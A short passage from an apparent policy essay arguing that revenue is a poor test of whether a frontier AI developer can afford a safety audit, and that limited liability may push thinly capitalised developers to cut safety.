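The case for sparing small companies from scrutiny is stronger for an ordinary start-up than for a frontier developer. A $5 million audit would take 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earned $50 million, but only 0.01 per cent if the company earned $50 billion. However, a company that can train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations probably has hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, even if it sells very little, so revenue is a poor measure of whether it can afford an audit. It may also have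 few assets left to pay for an accident, in which case limited liability gives it more reason to cut safety than a richer rival has.
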